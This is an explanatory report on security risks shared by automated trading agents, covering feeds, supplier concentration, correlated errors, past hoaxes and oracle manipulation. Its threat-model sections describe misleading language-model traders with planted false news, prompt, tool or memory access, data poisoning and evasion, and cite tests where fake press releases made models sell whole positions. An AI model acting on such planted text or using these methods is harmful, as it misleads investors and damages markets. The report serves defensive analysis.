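# Security risks shared by many automated trading systems and how to protect them

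## How automated trading systems work and how they are attacked

In automated trading, a computer program buys and sells shares, currencies or other assets. A *trading agent* is a program that decides on trades and places or proposes them without a person approving each one. Banks and specialist firms have run trading agents for decades, and hobbyists who can code have done so for years. In 2026 retail brokers began to let ordinary customers hand an account to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

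The owners of these agents compete, but their agents often depend on *shared components*, meaning data, software, models or services that many separately owned agents use. A fault in one shared component, or an attack on it, can affect many accounts at once. Following a single order shows where this can happen.

### One trade, from data feed to exchange

Suppose an agent holds 600 shares of a small company and receives a headline that the company has lost its largest customer. The headline arrives through a *data feed*, a continuous supply of prices, orders, news or other information. Exchanges sell price feeds, news agencies sell headlines, and resellers and analytics firms repackage both. In September the US retail broker Robinhood (2026) announced add-ons from eleven companies for its customers' agents, including investor-sentiment data from Nasdaq, records of congressional trading from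 Quiver Quantitative, and a tracker of social-media discussion about thousands of stocks from Narravance.

The model then turns the data into a decision. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write this step as a function:

π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

*m* is a snapshot of the market, made up of the day's opening, high, low and closing prices, the volume traded, and indicators computed from them. *x* is the text the agent has collected, such as news, social posts and company fundamentals. The agent outputs an action α (buy, sell or hold), a whole number of shares *q*, and two prices for closing the position later, a take-profit level and a stop-loss. A stop-loss order sells automatically once the price has fallen to a set point. For the headline above, the output might be "sell, 600". The inputs on the left-hand side all come from outside the agent and are its only contact with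 the world.

A trading firm often trains its own forecasting model on purchased price histories, using free software libraries. Someone who wants a language model usually rents one. Robinhood's customers choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

Before the system sends an order, a risk check should compare it with limits on position size and loss. The owner sets some of these limits and the broker sets others. Robinhood, for example, restricts an agent to the money in a dedicated account, and its new in-app agents need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) audited the code of seven open-source designs built on language models and found that none had a stop-loss or position limit outside the model.

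The order then goes to a broker, since only members can trade directly on an exchange. Conventional programs connect to the broker through a programming interface. Language models increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets them call outside services. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives connection steps for Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and Grok, among others, and names two sister companies behind each account: Robinhood Financial is the broker, and Robinhood Securities does the clearing, which is the work of making sure that shares and money actually change hands. Last, the exchange matches the order with one from the other side. (US retail brokers often pass orders to wholesale dealers instead, who trade at prices tied to those on the exchanges.)

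### What the order does to the price

An exchange keeps an *order book*, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders, by price. For the small company it might look like this just before the agent acts:

| Shares buyers want | Price | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| | $10.10 | 600 |
| | $10.02 | 300 |
| | $10.01 | 100 |
| 200 | $9.99 | |
| 300 | $9.98 | |
| 500 | $9.90 | |

A *market order* trades immediately at the best prices available. If the agent sends a market order to sell its 600 shares, it sells 200 at $9.99, 300 at $9.98 and the last 100 at $9.90. It collects $5,982, or $9.97 a share, and the highest price any buyer offers drops from $9.99 to $9.90. This change in price is called *price impact*. It depends on both the size of the order and how many shares buyers want near the current price, so in a heavily traded stock an order for 600 shares would barely move the price.

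A *limit order* sets the worst price its sender will accept. With a limit of $9.98, the agent would have sold only 500 shares, and the other 100 would have joined the book as an offer at $9.98. The limit protects the agent from a bad price, but it may leave some shares unsold.

*Short selling* is a way to profit from a fall in price. The short seller borrows shares, sells them, buys the same number back later and returns them to the lender. Suppose someone borrowed 100 shares and sold them at $10.00 shortly before the headline. After the agent's sale, the short seller enters a limit order to buy 100 shares at $9.91. A second agent, fed the same headline, then sends a market order to sell 600. That order fills the short seller's bid first, then the remaining bids for 400 shares at $9.90, and the last 100 shares go to lower bidders. The short seller has made $9, less the cost of borrowing,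 and would have made more with a larger position. If the short seller also wrote the headline, and it was false, the profit came from market manipulation.

The agents may have no tool for selling short. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the product's first weeks, agents could place only "long equities orders", which means they could buy shares and sell ones they already owned. An attacker could still sell short through an account elsewhere.

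### Kinds of trading agent and their speeds

The oldest trading agents are programs that follow fixed rules written by a person, such as selling when the price falls 2% below its average over the last hour. In *SoK*, a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call these programs "programmatic traders" and distinguish them from agents that plan for themselves.

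Machine-learning traders learn their trading rules from past data. Some use a model to predict the next price, or whether the price will rise or fall, from recent prices or order books. A short piece of ordinary code then turns the forecast into an order. Others use reinforcement learning, without a separate forecast. The model tries actions, usually in a simulated market, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earned money.

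In a *language-model trader*, a large language model makes trading decisions from both prices and text. The simplest version uses a single call to the model, as in the test agent from *Fake News, Real Crashes*, which is 130 lines of code. Other designs imitate the staff of an investment firm. In TradingAgents, an open-source system and the most widely used academic design, language models play every role. Analysts and researchers report first, a trader then proposes an order, a risk-management team debates the proposal, and a manager makes the final decision. FLAG-Trader, another academic design, combines a language model with reinforcement learning, and some systems combine a numerical price forecast with a language model's analysis of the news.

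These agents work at very different speeds. *Agentic Trading* (2026) reports that fixed rules and small neural networks, often with fewer than 100,000 adjustable numbers, respond in microseconds to milliseconds, while even a light language model takes hundreds of milliseconds. Wang and Saxena collected typical times from earlier literature of under 0.0001 seconds for high-frequency trading, under 0.1 seconds for algorithmic trading in general, about one second for trading within the day and about ten seconds for strategies that hold positions for days. They then timed TradingAgents, which took a median of more than 240 seconds per decision over five complete runs. They used the smallest model the software supports and the shortest reasoning setting, so other configurations should be slower.

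A language-model agent probably takes between a fraction of a second and several minutes to reason. *Fake News, Real Crashes*, by the same two researchers, says such an agent "reasons in milliseconds", but that does not fit their own measurement or the time a single model call takes.

A four-minute delay matters little to an agent that rebalances a portfolio every morning. It is serious when a price is collapsing, because the agent is acting on prices that are four minutes old, and a stop-loss that has to wait for the model comes too late. Speed also affects how an attacker can mislead an agent. An agent that acts within microseconds has no time to consult a language model about the news, so an attacker who wants to mislead it in the moment has to manipulate prices and orders. A language-model trader, by contrast, is vulnerable to anyone who can get a sentence into its feed.

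### How many language-model traders there are

Robinhood is the best-documented case. It opened its platform to customers' own agents in late May 2026, and by early July customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for them, as The Information reported. On September 29, Robinhood said that over 150,000 customers had such accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. On the company's October 27 earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that agentic accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

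Agentic accounts are a small part of Robinhood's business. The company had 27.7 million customers in the summer, so roughly one in 200 has opened an agentic account. The $250 million is less than a tenth of one percent of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, and averages about $1,700 per account, or less if customers kept opening accounts in October. Thirty million tool uses a day is about 200 per account, but a request for a price quote counts as a use, so the figure is a poor measure of trading.

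Autonomous agents do not run all of these accounts, either. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy. Advisory systems only make recommendations. Supervised systems carry out pre-approved kinds of transaction. Delegated systems act freely within a policy, and a person reviews them periodically. Fully autonomous systems receive only high-level goals and constraints. Mao and colleagues call a tool that needs human confirmation for its trades a "co-pilot". A Robinhood agent is a co-pilot when trade approval is on and probably a delegated agent when it is off. The published totals do not separate the two.

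Growth still looks likely. The first version required customers to link an outside AI tool, but the in-app agents announced in September need no technical setup. A planned feature called Loops will repeat a standing instruction around the clock. Wang and Saxena note that two other brokers, Interactive Brokers and Public.com, have also opened accounts to agents.

A trading system's popularity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, is a poor guide to how many people use it to trade real money. TradingAgents had more than 100,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) there by October 2026, but Wang and Saxena found that none of the seven releases they audited, including TradingAgents, contains code that sends orders to a broker. Anyone who wants to trade real money with one of them has to add that code, and nobody has counted how many people have.

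### What an attacker knows, touches and wants

Security researchers begin with a *threat model*, a set of assumptions about the attacker, including how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which small change to the input will alter the output. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's inputs and outputs. Many realistic cases fall in between, because an attacker who knows that thousands of customers choose from the same few models can rent those models and practise on them. An attack *transfers* if it was built against one model and also works on another.

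Attackers also differ in what they can access. Some can reach only the agent's sources, where they forge, delay or selectively alter information. Others can reach the agent itself through its prompts, tools or the memory it keeps between decisions. Wang and Saxena add a case specific to markets, in which an attacker already controls some agents and uses their trades or messages to mislead everyone else. An attacker with a brokerage account can also place orders that change the order book other agents take as input.

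*Fake News, Real Crashes* deliberately assumes a weak attacker, who can only post in public, knows nothing about the agent's prompt or model, and cannot take over an established news outlet. Wang and Saxena also assume the attacker has no capital or access to a broker, but this conflicts with their own example of how to profit from the attack, which is to sell the stock short before posting the fake news. In practice the attacker needs a brokerage account as well as a social-media login, which is only a small obstacle.

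An attacker may want profit, a rival's loss, disruption or a copy of someone's strategy. Results are usually reported as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the goal set by that study. Wang and Saxena first record what the agent does without interference, then repeat the decision ten times with the planted text and count the runs in which the action or the number of shares differs. By that standard, moving an agent from "buy" to "hold" counts as much as moving it from "buy" to "sell". A study that required a particular trade, or a loss of a given size, would report a lower rate for the same attack.

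Attacks cause three standard types of harm. An attack on *availability* stops or delays something, as when the data feed stops or the agent cannot reach its broker while holding a falling position. An attack on *integrity* corrupts the data, the model or the orders while everything appears to run normally. An attack on *confidentiality* exposes what the owner wanted to keep private, such as a strategy or a list of holdings. An agent can be tightly restricted against one type of harm but not another. For example, an outside agent connected to Robinhood can trade in only one account but can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts there, so someone who hijacked it could see into accounts where they could not trade.

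Attacks on availability mostly target the services around the model. Attacks that target the model's decisions or try to steal the model enter the pipeline at different points. *Data poisoning* happens upstream and corrupts what a model learns from or stores, such as price histories, training text or an agent's notes on its past trades. *Adversarial evasion* alters a trained model's live input so that it makes wrong decisions, without changing the model itself. False news and planted instructions also arrive through the live input, as text. In *model theft*, the thief either copies the model's files or records enough of the decisions it outputs to train an imitation.

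## When a shared component concentrates risk

A false headline can mislead one trading agent or thousands of them, depending on how many read the same feed. But a feed is not dangerous merely because it is popular. The claim that a shared component endangers a whole market rests on five premises:

1. Many agents depend on the component.
2. The component can fail, or someone can corrupt it.
3. Replacing it takes longer than the harm takes to happen.
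4. The agents react to the fault in similar ways.
5. Their combined trades are large enough to move prices.

If all five conditions hold for a news feed, a false headline makes many agents sell before anyone can switch to another feed. The price then falls for every shareholder, including those who have never used an agent.

### If one of the premises is false

When few agents use a component, the harm is limited to their owners. Large financial firms are still roughly in this position with agents built on recent AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), received answers from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*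 (2026). At most 9% expected to use agents for tasks such as executing trades, even counting plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times story relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The same is not true of conventional trading programs, which can share a price feed or an exchange connection without any AI agent being involved.

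Even if a shared component never failed and nobody could corrupt it, the agents using it could still all make the same trade.

The more often an agent trades, the sooner its owner needs a replacement, and the time available may be anything from hours to seconds. An outage costs almost nothing if a backup takes over before the agent's next decision.

If the agents react differently, some wrongly buy while others wrongly sell, and their orders partly cancel. Individual owners can still lose money, but the price moves less.

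Whether the combined trades move the price depends as much on how heavily the share is traded as on the agents. Robinhood's agentic accounts hold about $1,700 each on average, enough to buy 170 shares at $10. If six such accounts sold that many shares each at the same time, they would use up all 1,000 shares' worth of bids shown in the small company's order book in the previous section. In one of the most heavily traded US shares, thousands of such accounts could probably sell at once without much effect.

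Many owners can lose money at the same time even if prices never move, for example when an attacker drains accounts through a shared broker. The harm can reach people who do not use the component only if the agents' trades are both similar and large.

### Outages, compromises and similar behaviour

A *common-mode failure* occurs when a fault in a shared component makes many systems fail together. The simplest example is an outage, in which a data feed, model or broker stops and so does every agent that needs it. Owners usually notice quickly, but while agents are unable to send orders, they cannot close losing positions, and the market has fewer buyers and sellers.

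There is some evidence that an outage at an AI company can show up in market data. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found that ChatGPT outages were robustly associated with trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Most of the traders affected were presumably people consulting a chatbot, since the paper predates the retail agent accounts.

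Firms can also cause something like an outage themselves if many of them switch off their automated systems at the same moment. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this could deepen a crisis.

In a shared compromise, the component keeps running but its output is wrong. The cause may be an attacker or an accident. 凤凰网 gives the example of a supplier's faulty software update that makes several firms' systems miscalculate their risks at the same time. A backup that takes over only when the main service stops responding won't help, because the service keeps responding. An attacker also chooses the timing and direction of the error, and can sell short beforehand. A compromise can therefore be much worse for a trading agent than an outage of the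 same length.

Thousands of agents that use the same model and read the same true story may all decide to sell, even though no component has failed and nobody has done anything wrong. The FSB lists several ways in which firms come to share models and data. They copy one another, and they may have few good products to choose from. A supplier's model may also improve as more customers use it, which attracts more customers. Because suppliers often keep their training data secret, two firms can depend on the same data without knowing it. The FSB warns that a shock to firms with the same models and data could affect them as if they were a single institution. It adds that AI could also make trading more diverse if it helped firms build strategies of their own.

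### The effective number of independent agents

A standard statistical formula gives a rough measure of how much diversity is left when agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* agents places an order with an error, which is the difference between what it trades and what it should have traded. The errors all have the same variance, σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two agents, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

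If the errors were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/*n*, which shrinks as agents are added because mistakes cancel. With correlation, the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The effective number of independent agents is the number of unrelated agents whose average would be equally unreliable:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For 400 agents and ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 399 × 0.5 = 200.5, so the effective number is 400/200.5, or about 2. The fall is steep even at low correlations:

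| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Effective number of agents, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

Adding agents barely helps, because at a given correlation ρ the effective number of agents cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a million agents would count as no more than two.

If 400 agents are divided equally between two models that have nothing in common, and all agents on the same model make identical errors, the average correlation across all pairs is 199/399, just under 0.5, and the effective number is exactly 2. Customers of Robinhood's in-app agents choose between models from two companies, but the effective number of these agents isn't necessarily 2. Customers give different instructions, which lowers the correlation, and the two companies' models may make some of the same mistakes, which raises it.

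If each agent's error has a standard deviation of 100 shares and the errors are independent, the total error reaching the order book from 400 agents has a standard deviation of 100 × √400, or 2,000 shares. With a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, it is about 28,300 shares, roughly 14 times as large, even though each agent is just as accurate as before.

The formula gives every agent equal weight, although one large fund can outweigh thousands of small accounts. It also counts errors that don't lead to trades. For example, an agent that owns no shares and cannot sell short will not join a wave of selling. The most important limit is that ρ can change. Agents may look diverse for months and then all err together on the day someone corrupts their common feed, so an estimate from quiet periods is likely to be too low. The 0.5 here is only an illustration, and anyone applying the formula has to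 measure the correlation between real models.

### The Financial Stability Board's tests

Regulators usually approach the problem from the supplier's side. The FSB's 2025 report applies three tests to AI services. A service is *critical* to a firm if its failure could significantly impair the firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. This depends on the firm as well as the service. A language model is critical to an agent that relies on it to decide when to cut losses, and less so to an agent whose broker already holds a stop-loss order.

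*Concentration* means that many firms rely on one supplier or a few. The reliance can be indirect, since two analytics companies that look independent may run on the same cloud. *Substitutability* is how readily a firm can replace a service. Authorities can judge it from the cost and time of switching, the number of competitive suppliers, and the price and performance of the alternatives.

The FSB is concerned about services that fail these tests in combination, and about how quickly those services can recover. A service that fails only one test is not necessarily dangerous to the financial system. For instance, nearly every agent might use the same headline service, but if they can easily switch to an equally fast one, an outage is only a nuisance.

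These tests match the premises about dependence and replacement quite well, but they do not cover whether agents react alike or whether their trades move prices. The FSB's 2024 report treats that as a separate weakness, "market correlations". The other main ways it lists that AI could make the financial system less stable are dependence on suppliers, cyber attacks, and poor models, data and governance. The report found that a few companies dominate the markets for AI chips and cloud services, and that large providers of financial data had bought smaller competitors. It considered some concentration hard to avoid, because unit costs in these businesses fall as they grow.

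The 2025 report found that firms were adopting generative AI cautiously, with apparently limited use in critical operations. It also found "still little empirical evidence" that correlations caused by AI affect market outcomes. This is weak reassurance, because authorities were collecting little relevant data. The FSB's survey of its members in early 2025 received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Only a few respondents collected any data on AI-related correlations. Direct measures, such as stress tests or measurements of how AI models interact, did not exist. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. The FSB also found little sign that authorities were examining substitutability in depth, so the premise about replacement time remains largely untested.

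Some of the data that authorities collect is hard to compare. When firms buy a model and adapt it, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own work. Surveys generally do not include the AI suppliers. The FSB noted in 2024 that authorities see even less of what happens at lightly regulated firms.

All of this came before retail brokers opened accounts to language-model agents. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England said that advances in AI were making the financial system more interconnected through shared technologies and providers.

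### How concentrated the suppliers are

The UK surveys are among the best public sources on supplier concentration. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, the top three providers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The FSB points out that the share for models was only 18% in 2022.

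In the 2026 survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships, DIGIT reports. The increase from 73% may not mean much, since the regulators caution that the surveys differ in scope and in who answered. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms rated as highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53%. This last increase matters more because it suggests that firms are outsourcing systems they depend on. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security, according to 凤凰网.

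A supplier's share of all supplier relationships can understate how many firms use it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of the financial firms surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's, 35% used Anthropic's and 15% used DeepSeek's. The top three cloud providers served more than 80% of the firms. An OpenAI outage could therefore affect about three-quarters of these firms, even though OpenAI's share of all supplier relationships must be smaller because many firms use more than one supplier.

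The Cambridge percentages add up to well over 100, so many firms already use more than one model supplier. This should make switching easier, though not always quick. The FSB notes that changing models can be costly when a firm has designed its systems around a particular one.

These figures cover every use of AI at a financial firm, and none of them measures trading directly. In the 2026 UK survey, the largest area was operations and IT, with about 31% of systems. The figures are good evidence that firms depend on the same suppliers, but much weaker evidence that firms would make the same trades.

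### Whether large suppliers are safer

A large supplier can afford better engineers, more backup sites and a security team that works through the night. If a hundred trading firms each moved from a small supplier to the same large one, they might all be safer. The FSB partly agrees, listing better cyber and operational resilience among the benefits of well-resourced suppliers. It also warns that a firm with too many suppliers may find its systems hard to manage.

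A large shared supplier may fail less often than small ones but affect more firms each time. Suppose a hundred firms each use a different small supplier, and each supplier has a 10% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, ten firms a year suffer a failure, mostly on different days. If all hundred instead use one large supplier with a 1% chance of failure, the average drops to one firm a year, and each firm's chance of a failure falls from 10% to 1%. But about one year in a hundred, that supplier fails and all hundred firms are hit at once.

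The better arrangement depends on how the harm grows as more firms fail at once. If a hundred simultaneous failures are a hundred times as bad as one, the large supplier is much better. In a market they may be worse than that. Suppose the failure makes each firm sell, and each sale pushes the price down by the same amount. If a hundred firms sell together, the price falls a hundred times as far and each firm loses a hundred times as much, so their total loss is 10,000 times that of a single firm selling alone. The large supplier then causes an expected loss of 1% × 10,000 = 100 units a year, against 10 for the small ones. To equalize the expected losses, the large supplier would have to fail a hundredth as often as each small one, rather than a tenth as often. Real losses may grow more slowly, particularly in heavily traded shares.

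The objection is therefore right that a firm makes a sensible choice when it picks the more reliable supplier. That choice may still be bad for the market, because a joint failure would harm everyone else and the firm has little reason to take that harm into account.

The published figures are not enough to settle this question. The FSB's 2025 report gives no failure rates for large and small suppliers. A large supplier has better defences, but it is also a more rewarding target, so it may face more frequent and more skilled attacks. But a hundred small suppliers are rarely as independent as the example assumes. Specialised AI companies often rent from the same cloud providers, as the FSB notes, and a firm that doesn't buy from the large supplier directly may still depend on it through a smaller one.

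However, better security does not stop agents that share a model from behaving similarly. Even a model that cannot be compromised and never goes offline will produce similar outputs for thousands of agents that send it similar prompts.

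## Market data and news feeds

Prices and news come from a few sources and pass through several resellers, so an agent's owner may not know how many independent sources it has.

### How prices and news reach an agent

Prices arrive fastest through a direct feed from an exchange. Nasdaq's TotalView, for example, carries a message each time someone adds, changes or removes an order, and the subscriber's software rebuilds the order book from these messages. Nasdaq sends two copies of each feed, A and B, so that a subscriber who misses a message in one can take it from the other.

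A share listed on Nasdaq also trades on many other exchanges, so US exchanges jointly run two consolidated feeds, the securities information processors (SIPs). These combine quotes and trades from every exchange into a single stream, according to the SIPs' *SEC Grants Request for Exemption*. The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA) runs the feed for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and some smaller exchanges, and the other feed covers shares listed on Nasdaq.

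Vendors such as Bloomberg and Databento buy these feeds, convert them into a convenient format and resell them. Free interfaces, popular with hobbyists, are further downstream. They usually repackage someone else's data, often with a delay and with few guarantees of accuracy. Language-model agents mostly reach market data through the Model Context Protocol, as Mao and colleagues note, which adds another service between the exchange and the agent.

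Several data products can therefore depend on one source. When eSpeed, a Nasdaq trading platform, had a brief outage some years ago, customers of Bloomberg, Thomson Reuters and CQG may have lost its prices too, according to WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Reports eSpeed Data Outage*. An owner who paid for two of those products, one as a backup, could have lost both sets of eSpeed prices. A direct feed and a consolidated feed are a better pair, though both still depend on the exchange. In another old incident, described in WatersTechnology's *New York Exchanges Stumble*, Nasdaq could not send quotes to the consolidated feed for 23 minutes, but its direct feeds kept running.

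News travels in a similar way. A company sends a press release to a distribution service, which passes it to news agencies, websites and data vendors. The company also files disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, which publishes them. Filings are harder to fake but can be slow. For example, a US company has four business days to report that its chief executive has left. Social media is faster, and anyone can post on it. Wang and Saxena point out that agents typically scrape or summarise these posts without filtering them for accuracy.

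### Feeds that stop and feeds that are wrong

At 11:27 a.m. on October 15, 2026, a network fault at Nasdaq's data centre in Carteret, New Jersey, began causing gaps in the data from all three of its US share markets. The A and B copies of the data both came from Carteret, so the fault affected both. Nasdaq told customers to switch to a third copy from Chicago, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted*. Nasdaq announced a fix at 2:25 p.m. and said that trading had continued normally, as 鲍 reported in *纳斯达克：新泽西设施网络故障致数据馈送中断，当日已恢复正常*. An agent that relied on the two Carteret copies therefore had incomplete market data for up to three hours while trading continued.

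Backups can also fail for reasons unrelated to the original fault. On October 29, 2025, Databento's system for receiving TotalView missed messages during a microburst, a very short surge in traffic. (The busiest tenth of a second on the CTA's feed in early 2024 contained 324,500 messages, according to CTA's *Key Operating Metrics of Tape A&B U.S. Equities Securities Information Processor* (2026).) Databento would normally have moved customers to a second server, but a monitoring problem earlier that day had kept that server offline. Databento's *Unrecovered gaps in Live data for Nasdaq TotalView* (2025) adds that customers had no way to recover the missing data themselves. The software did mark the affected order books as possibly bad.

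Operators sometimes stop part of a feed on purpose. On January 29, 2026, the company that runs Canada's consolidated feed removed one faulty market, Nasdaq CXC, from the national best price, according to TMX Group's *Marketplace issue impacting TMX IP data* (2026). A day later it removed part of the Toronto Stock Exchange's data after permanently losing some messages, according to TMX Group's *Technical Issue Impacting TMX IP CDF-TSX (symbols A-D, M-Z)* (2026). A best price that leaves out a major exchange is incomplete, but traders can allow for a gap they know about. In the United States, the exchange that lists a share may halt trading in it if the consolidated feed fails or falls seriously behind, under amendments described in the Federal Register (2021).

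Other faults leave a feed running but make its data wrong. On April 27, 2026, US exchanges were due to start sending data on odd lots (orders smaller than the standard trading unit) to the consolidated feeds. That day, a software defect made NYSE's exchanges publish incorrect odd-lot data for some shares. They suspended the data on April 28 and resumed with a corrected version on April 29, according to the NYSE notice copied in Pingoru's *Intercontinental Exchange incident* (2026).

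A fault in June 2024 did more visible damage. During a software update, the CTA's feed published wrong price bands, the limits outside which exchanges may not trade a share. The wrong bands triggered trading halts, according to NYSE notices quoted by TipRanks. The Edge Singapore reported that about 40 stocks were halted and that odd trades showed a 99% fall in Berkshire Hathaway's share price. An agent with a stop-loss on Berkshire could have tried to sell immediately. The CTA ended the disruption after about 45 minutes by switching to a backup data centre that ran a different version of the software. A backup with the same update would probably have had the same fault.

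The same CTA feed had a reported availability of 100.00% for the first quarter of that year. Availability figures normally measure how long a system runs, so they are a poor guide to whether its data is correct.

### The Emulex press release

News feeds can also be wrong even when every computer works as designed. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student in California, was losing money on Emulex, a maker of components that connect computers to storage devices. He had sold 3,000 borrowed shares at an average of $80, but the price had since risen above $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000, according to the SEC's complaint (2000).

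Jakob had recently worked for Internet Wire, a press-release distributor. According to ClickZ's *The Real Inside Traitor*, Jakob used a college computer and a new Yahoo address to email the company a fake Emulex release at 7:45 p.m. on August 24 that looked like the work of a public-relations firm. The email followed Internet Wire's procedures and claimed that the company's sales department had already reviewed the release (Richtmyer, 2000, *FBI nabs Emulex suspect*).

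Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning, Eastern time. It claimed that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate a profit as a loss. The release carried Emulex's logo and the name and telephone number of a real contact at the company. Internet Wire's policy was to call to verify a release's source, but Emulex said nobody had called, according to CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000).

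Bloomberg, Dow Jones and CBS MarketWatch all repeated the story from the false Emulex release. According to the SEC, the first news service headline appeared at 10:13. Over the next 16 minutes, traders exchanged 2.3 million shares and the price fell 59%, from $103.94 to $43.00, cutting the company's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told the exchange that the release was false. The shares recovered in the afternoon and closed at $105.75.

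Investors still lost $110 million, according to the SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001). Nasdaq said SEC rules barred it from cancelling trades made before the halt, so anyone who had sold at $50 had no right to get their shares back. But in the Berkshire case, NYSE said it would cancel the bad trades.

Jakob made more than $241,000, over three-quarters of it from the recovery in the share price. Just before the halt, Jakob bought back the 3,000 borrowed shares for a profit of over $54,000, then bought another 3,500 shares and sold them three days later for a profit of over $186,000. An attacker who cannot sell short can still profit from a false report by buying shares after the price falls and selling them after it recovers.

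A judge later sentenced Jakob to 44 months in prison. In the SEC's civil case, the court ordered him to give up about $353,000 and pay a $102,642 penalty, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

### The Associated Press tweet

The 2013 hoax was much faster. It began with phishing attempts on the corporate network of the Associated Press (AP), using messages meant to trick staff into giving away access (MPR News, *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account*, 2013). A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army then took over the news agency's Twitter account. At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on April 23, the account posted a message that began "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House" and claimed that President Obama was injured, according to KQED (2013).

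Almost all US markets plunged within three minutes, according to a Reuters report carried by the Daily Maverick. Newsday reported that the Dow Jones index fell 143.5 points, or 0.98%, and that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. The Associated Press (2013) reported that oil also fell, and that traders bought US government bonds for safety, which lowered their yield. AP announced at 1:12 p.m. that the tweet was false. Prices recovered quickly, and the main share indexes ended the day higher.

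The $136.5 billion was a loss on paper, and most shareholders lost nothing. Those who sold during the dip did lose money, including anyone whose shares were sold by stop-loss orders. Some traders blamed automated trading for both the fall and the rebound, which is plausible given the speed, but this is only their impression.

### Why the name of the source was no protection

Both hoaxes would have passed a filter that accepts only trusted sources. The tweet came from AP's real account, and real news organisations published the Emulex headlines. Requiring several outlets to report a story would not have caught the Emulex hoax either, because three respected outlets repeated the same press release.

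Someone needed to check the Emulex story's *provenance*, a verifiable record of where information came from and whether anyone altered it. The story came from a new Yahoo address with no proven link to the company. Internet Wire was best placed to notice this, and one telephone call could have stopped the release. A trader who received only the Bloomberg headline could not have seen the address.

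The false AP tweet could have been caught by *corroboration*, which means requiring a second, independent source before acting on a claim. The hackers controlled AP's Twitter account but apparently not its newswire, which AP used to warn subscribers about the hack, according to Reason's *Hacked AP Twitter Feed Causes Brief Stock Market Slump* (2013). An agent that waited for the newswire to confirm the explosions would have received AP's denial instead.

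Trading systems need to check where a news report came from and whether other sources confirm it, even if a more capable model reads the news. Wang and Saxena argue that no filter that looks only at content can distinguish a fabricated report of a chief executive's arrest from a genuine one in the same form. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, all three language models they tested sold their whole position in response to the fake Emulex press release. None of the 15 academic trading designs they reviewed in the paper combines provenance checks with corroboration.

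### When the feed is right and the price is manipulated

Sometimes every feed reports a price correctly, but someone has manipulated that price. This is especially serious in crypto lending, where programs on a blockchain make loans against tokens. These programs cannot look up market prices, so they depend on an *oracle*, a service that supplies them.

Suppose an attacker owns a million tokens worth $1 each in a thinly traded market, then spends $1 million buying more and pushes the price to $5. The oracle correctly reports $5, so a program that lends up to 70% of a deposit's value lends $3.5 million against the original million tokens. The attacker never repays the loan. Even if all the tokens become worthless, the attacker still makes $1.5 million after subtracting their $2 million cost. Mango Markets, a crypto trading platform, lost more than $100 million to a scheme of this kind in October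 2022.

Adding more oracles does not help if they all read the same manipulated market. One defence is to average the price over time. If the price is $1 for 29 minutes and $5 for one, the half-hour average is $1.13, so an attacker has to sustain the false price for much longer. But the average is slow to register a real crash. If the token falls from $1 to $0.50, the average a minute later is still about $0.98, and the program lends far too much.

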